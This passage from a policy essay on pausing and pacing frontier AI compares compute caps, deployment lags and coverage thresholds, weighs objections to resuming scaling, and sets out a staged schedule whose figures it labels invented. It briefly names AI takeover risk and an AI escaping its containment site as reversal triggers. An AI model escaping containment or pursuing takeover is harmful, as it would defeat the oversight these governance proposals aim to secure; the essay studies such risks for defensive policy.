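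Companies would also have to decide where to get computing for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take it from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, taking enough from customers early on reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better.

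If this is right, spending more on safety early could matter more than modest delays. But the result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. A 51% chance of catastrophe also does little to justify resuming.

A waiting period instead makes researchers use older models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research computing but think combining the two would be best. The cap slows research immediately, while the effect of the waiting period grows as AI does more of the research.

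### How much time each measure buys

The table compares four estimates. All come from members of the AI Futures Project, so they probably share assumptions.

| Measure | Coverage | Estimated delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | One company | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Median from a model of AI progress |
| A 14-day wait before using new models in research | One company | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research | Median from the same model, if the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress |
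| A 15% cap on computing for capabilities from January 2027 | Leading AI companies | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Rough estimate |
| Plan A | The United States, China and about 98.5% of chips | About ten years until superintelligence | Dates in a scenario |

An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves AI. The milestones in the table differ, and the measures with wider coverage are also stricter, so the table can't show how much of the extra time comes from coverage alone.

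Lifland expects a 14-day wait to do more than the training delay, since it would apply to each new model.

A rough calculation supports the one-year figure for the cap. Reducing the share of computing used for research from 66% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the research computing, which would roughly halve research speed if speed follows the square root of computing power. An intelligence explosion that was a year away would then be two years away. But a holdout seven months behind and working at full speed would reach it in 19 months, five months before the companies under the cap. The holdout would arrive later only if it worked at less than about 80% of full speed. Lifland and colleagues argue that pacing at home would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models and worse methods to copy.

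Even if that is enough, Dean and Larsen expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

The ten-year delay in Plan A is mostly a choice the AI Futures Project made for its scenario. Wide coverage lets governments choose a delay much longer than any country's lead, but it doesn't produce that delay by itself.

### Objections to resuming early

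If members resume scaling before a holdout joins, the holdout may lose its main reason to join. It no longer risks being left out of negotiations about when to restart, and it can benefit from the members' progress. Members could respond by keeping some benefits for themselves. Under Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. But Astral Codex Ten says the new AIs would be available to everyone in the world. A country could stay outside and still use them, so the offer would be stronger if members gave access only to countries that accept inspections.

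Outsiders can also copy what members release, so each increase in the cap would, after a delay, raise the capability of holdouts too. Members can reduce this by keeping model weights secret and watching for customers who collect outputs on a large scale to train other models. Plan A's policy of publishing all research is reasonable when coverage is close to complete, but a holdout with 100,000 chips could make good use of published methods.

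Governments may also weaken the conditions when they become inconvenient. The European Union's limit on budget deficits is a discouraging precedent. When France and Germany broke it, finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them in November 2003, and the Union loosened the rules in 2005. An AI agreement could make this harder by requiring both the United States and China to approve any increase. Fixed numerical limits would help too, though governments would have to choose them carefully. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years, so a limit that seems tolerable for a short emergency would be far too high for a long period of scaling.

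Starting with democracies may make their rivals less willing to cooperate if the group is formed to keep those rivals behind. The Decoder, a technology news site, called Amodei's earlier proposal for an alliance of democracies "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition can inspect only places where governments already trust each other, while some of the greatest dangers lie elsewhere. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may also see little reason to obey them. Many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Ryan would give the most exposed countries a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. He also wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability.

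Some groups grow beyond their founders. In 1987, seven Western-aligned countries began the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of missile technology. Russia joined in 1995, and the group now has 35 members. But China applied in 2004 and is still not a member. A coalition of democracies might therefore attract many middle-sized states and still leave out the one whose cooperation matters most. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by including talks with China from the start, but China may have little interest in them if the export controls are certain to stay.

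### The case for waiting for full coverage

Full coverage could mean that every state able to build dangerous AI accepts the same limits and inspections, even if other countries do not. There are good reasons to keep the hold on scaling in place until those states accept them.

Raising the cap brings the most capable legal models closer to the dangerous level, so a member that later cheats, or an outsider that steals a model, needs less further progress to reach it. Even if governments restore the old cap after a stage fails, nobody can undo the knowledge gained during that stage.

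A ban on training more capable models is also easier to defend, because everyone can understand it and a government can recognise a clear breach. Once some increases are legal, companies can always argue for one more, and officials must judge each request. This matters most if governments are corrupt or poorly informed, because a mistake in setting a ceiling could be fatal.

However, some of the required states may never join. The agreement could collapse while the others wait, and more states would have to join as methods improve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. He prefers pacing because it lets governments speed up when they are comfortable with security and slow down when they are not.

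Members have the strongest reason to wait when a state outside the agreement has hundreds of thousands of chips and a serious AI programme, because raising their own cap can't make that programme safe. Insisting on signatures from states that have few chips and no means of getting more adds little safety and gives those states a veto over resuming.

### A sample schedule

The numbers in the following schedule are invented for illustration. It assumes that a dangerous training run takes 10²⁸ FLOP when the hold begins, that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that governments need six months to find and stop a violation. The schedule limits chips outside inspection to the number that could finish such a run in six months, counting the holdouts' chips and the best estimate of hidden ones.

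| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | One year into the hold | Two years | Three years |
| Coverage | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers, with under 210,000 H100s outside inspection | The same, plus all other states with large data centres, and under 70,000 outside | All states able to train frontier AI, and under 23,000 outside |
| Verification test | Inspectors catch 30 out of 30 staged violations at declared sites | They catch 300 out of 300, and find five hidden practice sites within three months | They pass again, and independent teams fail to break the containment |
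| Cap | 10²⁵ FLOP, in verified sites only | 10²⁶ FLOP, in verified sites only | A ceiling on capability, at or below the level of top human experts |
| Trigger for reversal | Inspectors lose access to a site for 14 days, or too many chips are outside | The same, or evidence that someone has stolen weights | The same, or an AI gets out of its site |

Any trigger would automatically restore the previous stage's cap, or the hold if the trigger came during the first stage. The parties would also have to stop using models trained above the restored cap.

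The limits on outside chips get stricter as the cap rises, because better methods make each chip more dangerous. For the same reason, the cap can't keep growing. After two years, a dangerous run would take about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eleven times a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, it would take less than four times that cap. The third stage therefore replaces the cap with tests of capability and containment, and goes no further than Plan A does before its long pause.

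These conditions would be hard to meet. If the world had computing power equal to 200 million H100s, the first stage would need coverage of about 99.9% and the last about 99.99%. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert Chinese project alone would have between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100s, so even the first stage might never begin. If a dangerous run took 10²⁹ FLOP instead, ten times as much computing power could remain uncovered at each stage. The first stage could then begin if the number of hidden chips matched the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 1.5 million, but the second could not.
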